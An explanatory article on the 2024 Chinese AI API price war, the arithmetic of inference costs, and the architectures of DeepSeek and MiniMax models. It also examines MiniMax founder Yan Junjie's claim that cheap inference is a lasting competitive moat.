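# Yan Junjie on the 2024 Chinese AI price war and MiniMax's API prices

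## What happened in the 2024 price war, and what makes a model cheap to run?

In May 2024, several Chinese technology companies cut the prices they charged businesses to use their large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some prices fell by more than 90%, and a few to zero. The companies disagreed about whether the low prices came from better engineering or a willingness to lose money.

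Yan Junjie runs MiniMax, one of the start-ups that had to compete at these prices. He is the Shanghai company's founder, chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer, according to Shen (2026), in *MiniMax CEO gives up salary as stock plunges 80% from peak*. Yicai Global's *MiniMax's Stock Doubles in Value* reports that he was previously a vice president at the research institute of SenseTime, a Chinese AI company. MiniMax makes text, video and speech models and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Yan believes that profit should come from using technical innovation to make models cheaper to run, not from higher prices, according to Yang (2026), in *MiniMax创始人闫俊杰：将一直开源直到实现AGI*.

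### Tokens, prices and costs

A business that wants a language model in its own product usually reaches it through an API (application programming interface). The business's software sends a request, and the provider runs the model and returns an answer. The provider charges for both the text sent and the text returned, by the token, which is roughly a word or part of one. Lim (2024), in *The race to lead China’s AI sector heats up*, equates 1,000 ChatGPT tokens with about 750 English words.

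The number of Chinese characters per token varies a good deal. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, equated 1.25 million tokens with 2 million characters, according to TechNode's *ByteDance surprises AI rivals with ultra-low cost Doubao model* (2024). *人工智能大模型“价格战”的原因及影响分析* (Wang and Wang, 2024), an analysis from the Chinese think tank CCID, puts a million tokens at only about 500,000 characters. Prices per token are therefore a rough guide to what a page of text costs.

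The published API price per million tokens is the list price. Providers usually quote one price for input (the text the customer sends), a higher one for output (the text the model writes) and a lower one for cached input, which the provider has already processed and kept. Inference cost is something else: what the provider itself spends to run the trained model on a request. A simple formula gives a first estimate of it:

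cost per million tokens = hourly hardware cost ÷ millions of tokens served per hour

For example, a chip that costs $2 an hour and serves 1,000 tokens a second produces 3.6 million tokens an hour, so each million costs about $0.56. If better software doubles the chip's throughput, the cost falls to about $0.28.

The $2 is realistic for a rented chip. Erdil (2025) used that rate for Nvidia's H100 in *Inference economics of language models*. Owning a chip can be cheaper. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) put the A800, an older Nvidia chip, at about $0.79 an hour for depreciation, electricity and maintenance.

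Throughput leaves more room for engineering. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) from memory and do arithmetic with them. For the simplest case, one chip and short texts, Erdil takes the chip time per token as the larger of two quantities:

chip-seconds per token = max( pN / bB , 2N / C )

Here N is the number of parameters, p is the number of bytes per parameter, B is the speed of the memory, C is the speed of the arithmetic, and b is the batch, the number of requests the chip handles at once. As the batch grows, the first quantity shrinks because the chip reads the parameters once for all the requests, while the second stays the same. A provider with many simultaneous customers can therefore lower its cost per token by increasing the batch up to pC/(2B). To lower the cost further, it needs a smaller model or a better chip.

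Idle time raises the real cost. A chip that works half the time costs twice as much per token. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) criticises the usual version of the formula, which assumes maximum throughput. It found that over 90% of the public cost calculators it surveyed take only a model's name and a token count as inputs.

DeepSeek, which set off the price war, later published figures that fit the formula well. Over one day in February 2025, it ran an average of 226.75 servers with eight Nvidia H800 chips each, as Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reported. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, this would cost $87,072 for 608 billion input and 168 billion output tokens, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*, or about 11 cents per million tokens. Each server processed 73,700 input tokens a second but only 14,800 output tokens,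 so input cost about 6 cents per million tokens and output about 30 cents, which explains the higher list price for output.

The cost also depends on the chip. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of running one DeepSeek model at $0.59 per million tokens on Nvidia's H100 and $0.082 on its newer GB200 system, at the same speed for each user.

Suppose the provider in the illustration lists its model at $0.80 per million tokens. With a cost of $0.56, its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the service, is about 30%. Doubling throughput lowers the cost to $0.28, which lets the provider cut its price to $0.40 and still keep a margin of about 30%. A rival whose cost is still $0.56 matches the $0.40 price and loses $0.16 on every million tokens. The rival is subsidizing its customers by selling below its inference cost and covering the loss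 with money from other business or from investors. Customers see the same price in both cases. A provider that had been charging far above cost could also cut its price by accepting a lower margin.

### The cuts of May 2024

DeepSeek, funded by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released its model DeepSeek-V2 on 6 May 2024 at 2 yuan per million output tokens. Baidu, China's largest search company, then charged 120 yuan for the same number from its Ernie 4.0 model. KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China* gives both prices and describes what followed.

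| Date | Company and model | Earlier price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | DeepSeek-V2 | new model | 1 (output: 2) |
| 11 May | Zhipu GLM-3-Turbo | 5 | 1 |
| 15 May | ByteDance Doubao | new price list | 0.8 |
| 21 May | Alibaba Qwen-Long | 20 | 0.5 |
| 21 May, four hours later | Baidu Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite | paid | free |

*Yuan per million tokens, for input where the company priced input and output separately. One yuan was worth about $0.14.*

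ByteDance advertised Doubao as 99.3% cheaper than the industry average. China Innovation Watch gives that average as 0.12 yuan per 1,000 tokens, or 120 yuan per million, which is what Baidu charged for Ernie 4.0. Doubao's price was 20% below DeepSeek-V2's input price from nine days earlier.

Alibaba cut Qwen-Long's input price by 97%, according to Chen (2024) in *Alibaba Cloud Slashes Main AI Model Price by 97% to World's Lowest*. It cut prices on nine of its Qwen models that day, according to Le in *Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance heat up price war in China’s AI market*. The two models Baidu made free had come out only in March, and corporate customers had paid for them until that Tuesday, according to BusinessLIVE's *Chinese tech giants slash prices of language models* (2024).

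Others followed within a day. Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba Cloud triggers a fierce battle* (2024) reported that Tencent had made the lite version of its model free and cut the prices of its standard and pro versions by 50–70%. The speech-technology company iFlytek also made a lite model free, and priced its top model at the equivalent of 21 yuan per million tokens. But Lee Kai-Fu, chief executive of the start-up 01.AI, kept the price of its Yi-Large model at 20 yuan. Alibaba cut prices again in September and at the end of December, according to Global Times' *Chinese tech giants continue to slash prices of LLMs*.

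Some of these cuts reached the companies' best models. DeepSeek-V2 was DeepSeek's leading model, and Lim describes Doubao Pro, the version at 0.8 yuan, as ByteDance's top of the line. It is less clear whether Qwen-Long was Alibaba's best. Alibaba presented it as its main model and the equal of OpenAI's GPT-4, but Wallstreetcn mentions a "max" version of Qwen at 120 yuan per million tokens, six times Qwen-Long's price before the cut.

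Baidu's free models were lighter versions of Ernie, as Lim and Le both note, although Wallstreetcn calls them "main models". Zhipu cut the price of an entry-level product but left its stronger GLM-4 at 100 yuan per million tokens, as Wang and Wang point out. They found that the free models were mostly lightweight and that general-purpose models had become almost free. They also found that prices had stayed the same for high-performance and specialised multimodal models, and for fine-tuning and deployment, the services a business buys when it adapts a model to its own use.

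### How DeepSeek-V2 became cheap to run

The journalist Lily Yu, who interviewed DeepSeek's founder in July 2024, attributed the low price to two features of the model's design that reduce arithmetic and memory use, respectively.

The arithmetic saving comes from a mixture of experts. An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture of experts divides much of the network into smaller blocks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) describes the steps. The model scores each expert by comparing its current representation of the token with a vector that stands for that expert. The highest-scoring experts process the token, and the model adds up their outputs, weighted by score. DeepSeek's version also has a few shared experts that process every token and hold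 common knowledge, so the specialised experts don't have to duplicate it.

DeepSeek-V2 has 236 billion parameters and uses 21 billion of them per token. Training it takes 155 billion arithmetic operations per token, compared with 394 billion for a dense Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. These figures come from *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, by DeepSeek's own engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025). Running the trained models would take about 42 billion and 144 billion operations per token, using Erdil's figure of two operations per parameter used and leaving attention aside. Some of this reduction in computation is offset because the chips still have to hold all 236 billion parameters, and tokens have to travel over a network to the chips that hold their experts.

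The memory saving is in attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the others. To avoid repeating work, the model stores a "key" and a "value", two sets of numbers, for every token it has processed. This store grows with the conversation, and the chip has to read through it to write each new token. Modern chips do arithmetic much faster than they fetch numbers from memory, so fetching becomes the bottleneck, as Zhao and colleagues explain.

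DeepSeek reduces memory use with multi-head latent attention, which stores one compressed vector in place of the full keys and values. Standard attention runs h parallel "heads", each with vectors of length d, and stores 2hd numbers per token in each layer of the network. DeepSeek-V2 stores 4.5d, of which 4d is the compressed vector and 0.5d is information about the token's position. With 32 heads, for example, it would store 4.5d numbers instead of 64d, or about 7% as many. Yu puts memory use at 5–13% of the usual amount.

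The successor model, DeepSeek-V3, uses the same method and needs about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B. A conversation of 100,000 tokens would take up roughly 7 gigabytes instead of 52. The provider can use the freed memory for other customers' conversations, so it can process larger batches, generate more tokens per hour and spend less on each token. However, attention's computation still grows with the square of the text's length, which Zhao and colleagues regard as a serious obstacle for very long texts.

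### Liang Wenfeng's account

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told Yu that the company had calculated its costs and set its price slightly above them, saying "we don't subsidize nor make exorbitant profits". In a second translation, MR Online's *Interview with Deepseek Founder* (2025), he also describes a modest margin over cost. Liang said that costs had fallen while DeepSeek explored new model designs, that he thought AI should be affordable to everyone, and that other companies' reaction had surprised him.

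His claim about DeepSeek's margin is plausible. If a chip costs $2 an hour, a provider charging V2's prices breaks even at about 4,000 input tokens or 2,000 output tokens per chip each second. DeepSeek's published figures for February 2025 work out to roughly 4,000 and 1,850, excluding input tokens read from the cache. Those figures are for later models, which use 37 billion parameters per token. V2 uses 21 billion, so it should have been cheaper to run. High-Flyer also owned its chips, and KrASIA cites an estimate of over 70% gross margin for its computing cluster, though only at peak use.

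Liang was blunter about his rivals. He said that Zhipu had cut the price of only an entry-level product, and that ByteDance was the first to bring a flagship down to DeepSeek's price, which forced the other large companies to follow. He said these companies had much higher costs than DeepSeek, and that he had never expected anyone to sell at a loss, but that the price war came to follow the "subsidy-burning logic of the internet era". Wallstreetcn and Wang and Wang both compared it to the competition between ride-hailing companies, which once spent heavily to win passengers from each other.

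This is a competitor's view, and Liang gave no figures for anyone else's costs. Tan Dai, president of ByteDance's cloud unit Volcano Engine, instead attributed Doubao's price to the model's structure and better scheduling of computing work. He also argued that heavy use lowers the unit cost of inference, which is the batching effect described above. An unnamed insider close to Volcano Engine later said that the early Doubao APIs had earned reasonable margins and that a successor, Doubao-1.5-pro, earned 50%, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Launches Doubao-1.5-pro Model with 50% Gross Margin*. The insider is not a neutral source either, but the claim about margins is more specific than Liang's remark about ByteDance's costs.

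Baidu clearly offered its free models below cost, since inference always costs something. It could afford to because light models cost little to run and, as Wang and Wang note, its cloud platform still charged for deployment, fine-tuning and data management. KrASIA describes the large companies' models as a "storefront" for such services.

Alibaba had a similar motive. Its cloud revenue had grown by only 3% in the latest reported quarter, and Wallstreetcn read the price cut as a way to draw developers onto its cloud. It is harder to tell whether Qwen-Long sold below cost. No engineering gain cuts the cost of running a model fortyfold overnight, so either the old price of 20 yuan per million tokens was far above cost or the new price of 0.5 yuan was below it. At $2 per chip-hour, the new price covers the cost of input only if each chip processes about 8,000 tokens a second, twice what DeepSeek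 managed nine months later, excluding cached tokens.

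## What did Yan Junjie say about the price cuts?

Yan publicly welcomed the price war in July 2024, two months after DeepSeek started it. He spoke again about users, inference cost and profit several times over the next two years, and he developed the argument now associated with him in those later remarks.

### The World AI Conference, July 2024

On 4 July 2024, Yan joined a panel at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. *"Killer AI Apps" Expected in Three Years* (Sun, 2024) reports that he called the general fall in prices positive. He said lower costs would bring AI companies more users and longer use, and the extra traffic would help them find better business models.

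Yan thought Chinese companies were competing on price because most of their models and products were similar, and that this competition drove technical innovation. Liang Wenfeng, by contrast, had said that DeepSeek innovated first and its low price followed. Both accounts can be true, since one company's low-priced model can force the others to look for ways to cut costs.

Yan considered error rates the more urgent problem. He put them at 60–70% for many Chinese models and 30–40% for GPT-4, and wanted single digits within six months to a year. If a customer simply repeats a request until the answer is right, and each attempt is equally likely to fail, the cost of a correct answer is:

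cost per correct answer = price per attempt ÷ (1 − error rate)

At a 65% error rate, a correct answer costs on average 2.9 times the price of one attempt. Lowering the error rate to 5% reduces that to 1.05 times, a saving of 63%, compared with the 97% customers saved from Alibaba's price cut. So Yan's ranking makes sense only if mistakes do more harm than wasting tokens. They usually do, because someone has to notice them. Yan's own reason was that frequent errors put users off.

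Yan was more pessimistic about start-ups' chances. The investor Zhu Xiaohu had predicted that no independent model company would survive five years, and Wen (2024) reported for Sina Technology that Yan called this "a big challenge". Yan expected only five large-model companies to remain worldwide. He said that when the internet moved to mobile phones, the older companies kept about 60% of the market and newcomers took 40%. He thought the split in AI might be 70:30, 80:20 or even 90:10 in favour of the older companies, and that start-ups' real competitors were the giants. Two of those giants, Alibaba and Tencent, were investors in MiniMax, and both had cut their prices in May.

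Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, was on the same panel and liked the price war less. He said that it benefited users but did not follow normal business logic and would not last, according to Wallstreetcn's *Zhang Peng, CEO of Zhipu AI* (2024). He attributed the cuts mainly to better technology and lower costs, but warned against taking them too far. Zhipu itself had cut the price of an entry-level model by 80% in May.

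Zhang therefore came closer than Yan to distinguishing price cuts made possible by technology from other cuts. In the remarks that Sun and Wen report, Yan does not mention subsidies or accuse anyone of selling at a loss. Zhang's forecast was premature at best. A year later, TechNode (2025) described the price war as intensifying and reported that custom projects that had sold for over 10 million yuan in 2023 were being offered for as little as 200,000.

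### Buying users, January 2025

In January 2025, the month MiniMax released its first open models, Yan said the Chinese AI industry had wrongly come to believe that "more users equals faster model improvement", and that companies were therefore spending huge sums on user traffic. KrASIA's *Forget the price wars* (2025), a translated article from the Chinese outlet 36Kr, quotes him without naming the interview.

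This remark is about buying users, not API prices. The article's example of such spending is advertising. China's ten largest AI apps had run over 6.25 million advertisements, at a cost of about 1.5 billion yuan ($210 million). 36Kr also argues in the article that technical optimisation is the key to surviving a price war, but this is its own argument, not a statement by Yan.

Yan's criticism could also apply to API prices. Wang and Wang list lower costs, competition for users and the desire for data among the main reasons for the 2024 cuts. A company that sold tokens at a loss because it hoped the data would improve its model would be making what Yan described as a mistake.

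This is somewhat at odds with what he said before and after. In 2024 he had welcomed extra users as a way to find business models, rather than to improve the AI models themselves. By November 2026 he was saying that outside developers who build on MiniMax's open models create a feedback loop that helps the models improve faster. Perhaps the difference is that these developers adapt and test the models, while people who download an app after seeing an advertisement mostly just chat with it.

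### The tenfold forecast, July 2025

A year after the panel, Yan said in a keynote at the same Shanghai conference that inference cost for leading models had fallen tenfold in the past year and could fall tenfold again in the next year or two. He credited advances in computing networks and optimisation algorithms, according to the transcript MiniMax (2025) published.

He did not expect total computing use to fall. A chatbot conversation had needed a few thousand tokens a year earlier, but a single interaction with an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, could now use millions. Suppose tokens cost $1 per million at first:

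| | Tokens | Cost per million | Cost of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, before the first fall | 3,000 | $1.00 | $0.003 |
| Agent task, after one tenfold fall | 3 million | $0.10 | $0.30 |
| Agent task, after two | 3 million | $0.01 | $0.03 |

*Illustrative figures based on Yan's orders of magnitude.*

Even after two tenfold falls in token prices, the agent task costs ten times as much as the original chat. It also accomplishes far more, so the customer may be glad to pay. This is the best support in Yan's remarks for the idea that cheaper tokens can increase a provider's revenue.

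Yan also said that models had not grown much in the previous year and a half because people avoid slow models. He said companies were instead putting their extra computing power into research, where good experiments and ideas also matter, so the gap between rich and poor laboratories was narrowing. His point about size no longer held by the summer of 2026, when Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had about 2.8 trillion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max about 2.4 trillion, according to Zhidx's *“智能vs成本”这道送命题，被MiniMax破解了？* (2026).

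### From low prices to a "moat"

In later comparisons with American companies, Yan sometimes spoke of cost and sometimes of price. In 2025 he said that the best Chinese models had reached 95% of the performance of the best American ones at a tenth of the cost. In an interview with Global Times, he said that MiniMax's M2 matched top models in programming and tool use at a tenth of their price. The second claim is easy to check against list prices, but it is not evidence for the first, which is about cost.

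In March 2026, on MiniMax's first results call as a listed company, an analyst asked how it would compete with giants, start-ups and open models. Yan answered that success in AI "isn't simply burning cash or resources" and depends on how fast a model improves. He was talking about research efficiency, not rivals' prices. The quotation comes from Futu's *MINIMAX Full-Year 2025 Earnings Live Broadcast* (2026), an automatic transcript of an interpreter's English. On the August results call, Yan said that only a company that minimises the unit cost of intelligence can maximise the level of that intelligence.

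Yan gave his fullest explanation in a podcast released on 3 November 2026. Lawrence Burns, an investment manager at the British trust Scottish Mortgage, asked him how MiniMax, which was still losing money, would become profitable. Yan replied that lowering inference cost through technical innovation was a moat (an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy) for both revenue and future profit, according to TMTPost's *下跌周期中的MinMax*.

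Yan gave two reasons. Lower costs let MiniMax charge less and reach more customers, many of whom don't need the world's best model for everyday office work or programming, as NetEase's *MiniMax创始人罕见公开访谈* (2026) explains. Lower costs also make post-training cheaper. In this stage, a model that has already learned from a large body of data attempts tasks and learns from feedback on the results, and every attempt requires running the model. Burns compared this to a golfer who pays less for practice balls than another golfer and so can practise more on the same budget. Yan agreed and said that MiniMax might one day have the world's largest post-training system.

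The interviewer, Burns, was an interested party. Scottish Mortgage invested about £20 million when MiniMax listed, has since sold shares for about £40 million and still holds about £20 million worth. But he named price competition and the rising cost of research as threats to MiniMax's profits. The section "Low inference costs as a 'moat'" takes up only about two of the 53 minutes in the episode of Scottish Mortgage's *Invest in Progress*, according to its timecodes.

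### The argument, step by step

Yan's remarks from 2024 to 2026 add up to roughly the following:

1. Better engineering can greatly reduce inference cost.
2. A company with lower costs can charge less without selling at a loss.
3. Lower prices bring enough extra use to increase revenue.
4. Lower inference cost also makes post-training cheaper, so the model improves faster.
5. The company keeps its cost advantage for long enough to profit from it.

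Yan has said most of this in one form or another. The claim that the advantage lasts is implicit in the word "moat".

The contrast between technical gains and subsidy is reconstructed from Yan's January 2025 criticism of buying users, his March 2026 remark about burning cash and his November 2026 account of profit, where the alternative he rejected was raising prices. He did not draw the contrast in his reported remarks of July 2024. Liang did explicitly contrast a price set above cost with burning subsidies. Yan's position is compatible with Liang's, but Yan is not known to have condemned subsidised API prices in 2024.

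The first two steps are sound, because DeepSeek-V2 had already shown how much a model's design can save, and the second step is arithmetic. The remaining steps are more doubtful.

**Extra use.** If a company cuts its price tenfold and keeps the same percentage margin, its gross profit grows only if customers use more than ten times as many tokens. Yan's figures for agents suggest a much larger increase, but low prices are only part of the reason. Agents use millions of tokens because models became good enough to work through long tasks, and use might have grown a great deal even at higher prices. Even if total use grows, a company that cut its price may not get the extra customers, since its rivals may have cut theirs too.

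In post-training, the number of practice attempts a company can afford is its budget divided by the cost per attempt. Halving that cost doubles the number of attempts, but a rival that has ten times the budget and pays twice as much per attempt can still make five times as many. *MiniMax创始人罕见访谈* (Tang, 2026) quotes Stanford figures that put American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's $12.4 billion.

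So far, the Chinese models have stayed closer to the American ones than this ratio suggests. In March 2026, the top American model was rated 1,503 on Arena, where people compare two models' answers, and the top Chinese model was rated 1,464. On the usual Elo scale, the American model would win about 56% of direct comparisons. Efficiency may explain part of the small gap, but so may diminishing returns to computing power. TMTPost also points out that more attempts help only if the tasks are well chosen and the grading is accurate.

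### Does a technical gain stay exclusive?

Suppose, as Yan said in 2024, that competing models are much alike. Customers then buy the cheapest, and the company with the lowest cost can charge no more than about what the next-cheapest company spends. If rivals refuse to sell at a loss, its gross profit is at most:

profit per million tokens = next-cheapest rival's cost − own cost

In the earlier illustration, two providers have costs of $0.28 and $0.56 per million tokens. The efficient one can charge just under $0.56 and earn almost $0.28. When the other copies its software, competition pushes the price towards $0.28, so the profit disappears and customers keep the benefit of the innovation.

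Yan's tenfold forecast is therefore a problem for his moat, because it was about leading models in general. If both providers' costs fall tenfold, to $0.028 and $0.056, the gap shrinks to $0.028, and the efficient provider needs ten times the volume to earn the same gross profit, unless its cost falls faster than everyone else's.

MiniMax's history suggests that such leads can be short. It put over 80% of its computing resources into mixture-of-experts models in 2023 and released what KrASIA calls China's first large model of this kind in early 2024. DeepSeek-V2, also a mixture of experts, started the price war that May. Leads in newer techniques also seem to be short. Zhipu has tried combining two forms of attention that need less compute, Moonshot has worked on both attention and experts, and Tang says they are all pursuing the same goal by different routes.

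DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Tencent Cloud announced API price cuts in the first half of 2026, several of them over 90%. Securities Daily's *技术突破驱动成本下降* (2026) attributed the cuts to technical breakthroughs. TMTPost's *智谱和MiniMax，进入“低价增长”时代* reported that DeepSeek cut prices again in September with V4.1 Flash. If Securities Daily's attribution is right, several companies found large savings at about the same time, so such savings were not unique to MiniMax.

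The best reply is that a company can stay ahead even if rivals copy its techniques. If they take six months to copy a cost saving, the company can find another in the meantime. Yan made this kind of argument in March 2026, when he pointed out that MiniMax had gone from M2 to M2.5 in 108 days. He also conceded that no company could guarantee permanent leadership. The defence is reasonable, but it makes the company's advantage depend on continued research, which thin margins may not fund.

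### Can a richer rival outlast it?

A rival with other income does not have to copy anything. It can sell at a loss until the more efficient company runs out of money. How long each can last is easy to estimate:

time = money available ÷ (loss per million tokens × millions of tokens sold per day)

Suppose the rival, whose cost is $0.56 per million tokens, cuts its price to $0.20 and the efficient company matches it. The rival then loses $0.36 per million tokens and the efficient company loses $0.08. If each serves a trillion tokens a day, they lose about $131 million and $29 million a year. The rival loses money 4.5 times as fast, so it can outlast the efficient company only if it is prepared to spend more than 4.5 times as much. Efficiency therefore helps a small start-up last longer, but a company the size of Alibaba or ByteDance could probably afford to outlast it.

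Yan's own July 2024 forecast gives this objection some weight. If incumbents take 70–90% of the market, they will have customers and income that most start-ups lack. Wang and Wang also expected the price war to squeeze start-ups. But the incumbents may still stop selling at a loss, either because they tire of it or because they prefer to use their scarce chips for customers who pay more.

A start-up can also refuse to match the price if its model is different enough. 01.AI kept its price unchanged in May 2024. In July 2026, Moonshot charged 20 yuan per million uncached input tokens for Kimi K3, up from 6.5, and 100 yuan per million output tokens, up from 27. Two days after the release, it stopped taking new consumer subscriptions to save computing power for existing users. Evidently, Moonshot still had more demand than it could serve after raising prices sharply, at least for a while. That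 counts against the general claim that AI companies' profits don't come from higher prices. It also fits Yan's view of the 2024 price war, which is that companies compete on price because their products are alike.

When Burns asked how MiniMax would compete with ByteDance and Alibaba, Yan pointed to open models. Businesses and governments can adapt these to their needs and run them on their own hardware, which keeps their data private. But customers who run the models themselves buy no tokens from MiniMax. Other providers can also run the models, and Google, Amazon's AWS and Fireworks AI had all deployed M2.5 by March 2026. These providers benefit from any savings built into the model's design, so MiniMax keeps to itself only the savings from how it runs the model.

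MiniMax has kept some control over its video model H3. It offers the component that interprets complex inputs only as a hosted service, and businesses whose H3 products earn over $20 million a year need MiniMax's written permission.

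## How did MiniMax cut its costs, and what did it charge up to M2?

In May 2024, MiniMax charged 30 yuan per million tokens for its best text model. By January 2025, it charged 1 yuan for input and 8 for output. MiniMax-M2, released in October 2025, has a higher list price than the January model, even though it needs less computing because it uses about a fifth as many parameters per token.

| Launch | Model | Parameters used per token | Input price | Output price |
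|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | abab6.5 | – | $4.20 | $4.20 |
| April 2024 | abab6.5s | – | $1.40 | $1.40 |
| January 2025 | MiniMax-Text-01 | 45.9 billion | $0.20 | $1.10 |
| June 2025 | MiniMax-M1 | 45.9 billion | $0.40 | $2.20 |
| October 2025 | MiniMax-M2 | 9.8 billion | $0.30 | $1.20 |

*List prices per million tokens. The abab prices are from mid-May 2024, converted from yuan. M1's input price is for requests of up to 200,000 tokens.*

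### The abab models and the price war

MiniMax's early work on mixtures of experts led to abab6, which cost 100 yuan per million tokens. Its successor, abab6.5, came out on 17 April 2024 at 30 yuan. It has a trillion parameters, according to MiniMax's *The General Large Language Model abab6.5 Series* (2024). A more efficient version built with the same training data and techniques, abab6.5s, cost 10 yuan. MiniMax was already selling abab6.5 for 70% less than abab6 when DeepSeek-V2 appeared on 6 May.

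There is no record of MiniMax cutting its API prices that month. KrASIA's article about MiniMax names six companies that followed DeepSeek in cutting prices, but MiniMax is not one of them. Wang and Wang name companies that had cut prices and others that had not, such as Huawei, but don't put MiniMax in either group. In mid-May, input for abab6.5s cost ten times as much as input for DeepSeek-V2. MiniMax may not have cut its own prices by the time Yan welcomed falling prices in July.

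MiniMax may have cut its price for this model later. In an undated listing, *abab6.5s-chat*, the reseller 302.ai offers the model at $0.154 per million tokens, or about 1.1 yuan. This is weak evidence, because resellers can set their own prices. But if MiniMax cut its price for the same model by almost 90%, the cause was more likely competition than engineering.

### How linear attention works

MiniMax-Text-01, released in January 2025, replaced most of its standard attention with a cheaper kind, linear attention. In both kinds, the model computes a query, a key and a value for each token, each a list of d numbers. Standard attention then takes three steps:

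1. It compares every query with every key. A text of n tokens gives n × n scores.
2. It applies a function called softmax, which turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
3. It adds up the values for each token, using these weights.

A text twice as long has four times as many scores, which is why the computation grows with the square of the length.

Linear attention leaves out softmax. What remains is a multiplication of three tables of numbers, Q, K and V, which hold the queries, keys and values. The grouping doesn't affect the result, just as (2 × 3) × 4 equals 2 × (3 × 4):

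(QKᵀ)V = Q(KᵀV)

The left side produces the n × n table of scores. The right side starts with KᵀV, a table that stays d × d however long the text is. In MiniMax-Text-01, d is 128 for each attention head. For a text of 100,000 tokens, the left side's table has 10 billion numbers and the right side's has 16,384, and the right side takes about 780 times fewer multiplications. Softmax rules out this shortcut because it has to be applied to the individual scores before they are multiplied by V.

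But a model that writes text from left to right may use only earlier tokens, so it has to build up KᵀV as a running total, one token at a time. This is slow because chips work best on many calculations at once. MiniMax's version, lightning attention, divides the text into blocks. It uses the ordinary order of multiplication within each block, where the table of scores is small, and the running total for everything before that block. *MiniMax-01* (2025) shows that the work is then proportional to nd² + nBd, where B is the block size, so doubling the length of the text only doubles the work.

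### Why MiniMax-01 kept some standard attention

The running total has a fixed size, so it can't preserve every detail of a long text. Standard attention is better at finding details because it goes back over all the earlier tokens each time, which MiniMax's researchers compare to going through a book. In their experiments with models of up to 7 billion parameters, pure lightning attention did about as well as standard attention on most tasks but was poor at finding a fact hidden in a long text. They concluded that linear attention alone was unsuitable for large language models.

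They therefore used standard attention in every eighth layer, or 10 of the model's 80 layers. In a test of models with 3 billion parameters, this hybrid of standard and lightning attention scored 98.0 at finding hidden facts. Hybrids that replaced lightning attention with sliding-window attention, in which each token can draw only on the most recent tokens, scored between 40.9 and 57.9.

The saving depends on the length of the text. Leaving out small terms, the paper's formulas for the amount of arithmetic, relative to a model with no attention scores to compute, are:

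standard attention: 1 + n / 6D

hybrid: 1 + n / 48D

D is the model's width, which is 6,144 for MiniMax-Text-01. The hybrid needs about 84% as much arithmetic as standard attention for 8,000 tokens, 36% for 100,000 and 16% for a million. The formulas are for dense models, so these percentages are approximate, but they show that linear attention saves little on a short chat.

MiniMax also chose the model's size with running costs in mind. The model's 456 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fit on a single machine with eight chips and 640 gigabytes of memory, which avoids slow traffic between machines. MiniMax's software for lightning attention used over 75% of the theoretical arithmetic speed of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China.

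The launch price was 1 yuan for input and 8 yuan for output, according to Pandaily's *MiniMax Unveils Open-Source AI Models Featuring Lightning Attention for Ultra-Long Contexts*. The input price was 90% below that of abab6.5s in May 2024, but the output price was only 20% lower. According to KrASIA, the model matches the best models with a tenth of GPT-4o's computation. Outsiders can't check the computation comparison because OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size.

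### MiniMax-M1: the same design at twice the price

MiniMax-M1 is a version of Text-01 that MiniMax trained to reason at length before answering. It has the same hybrid attention and number of parameters. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that M1 needs less than half the arithmetic of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 to write 64,000 tokens, and about a quarter to write 100,000. These are theoretical counts, not measured costs. For short answers, M1 probably needs more arithmetic than R1, because it uses 45.9 billion parameters per token and R1 uses 37 billion.

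M1 also gives some support to Yan's claim that cheaper inference makes post-training cheaper. Reinforcement learning, the practice stage of its training, took three weeks on 512 H800 chips, which would cost $534,700 to rent. This excludes the cost of building Text-01 and of first training it on another 7.5 trillion tokens. The savings came from MiniMax's new training algorithm as well as from attention. In a separate test on a Qwen model, the algorithm matched a rival method's mathematics score in half as many steps.

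The hybrid design also caused the software that ran the model to give slightly different numerical results from the software that trained it, and M1 stopped improving until the researchers fixed the mismatch.

MiniMax lists M1 at $0.40 for input and $2.20 for output, twice the price of Text-01. The cost of producing a token probably didn't double, because the two models share a design. M1's longer answers require more attention computation, but the higher price probably also reflects what customers will pay for a reasoning model.

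Other parts of the price list follow costs more closely. For requests with over 200,000 input tokens, MiniMax charges $1.30 per million input tokens, 3.25 times its price for shorter requests. By the hybrid formula above, a text of a million tokens takes about 3.3 times as much arithmetic per token as one of 100,000. MiniMax also charges about half price for batch requests, which a provider can usually process when its chips would otherwise be idle.

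### Why M2 went back to full attention

M2 uses standard attention in all 62 layers and reduces computation through its experts instead. It has 229.9 billion parameters but uses only 9.8 billion per token. Each layer has 256 small experts, eight of which process each token, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

They had tested small experts on a model that uses 2 billion parameters per token. They replaced 32 experts with 128 smaller ones and used eight at a time instead of two. This kept the number of parameters used per token the same but gave the model many more combinations of experts to choose from. Its score rose from 19.6 to 24.1 on a mathematics test and from 29.7 to 32.5 on a programming test.

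M2 also has a module that drafts upcoming tokens, which the main model then checks in a single pass. Raschka points out in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that this can speed up text generation without changing the result, but only if the software running the model supports it.

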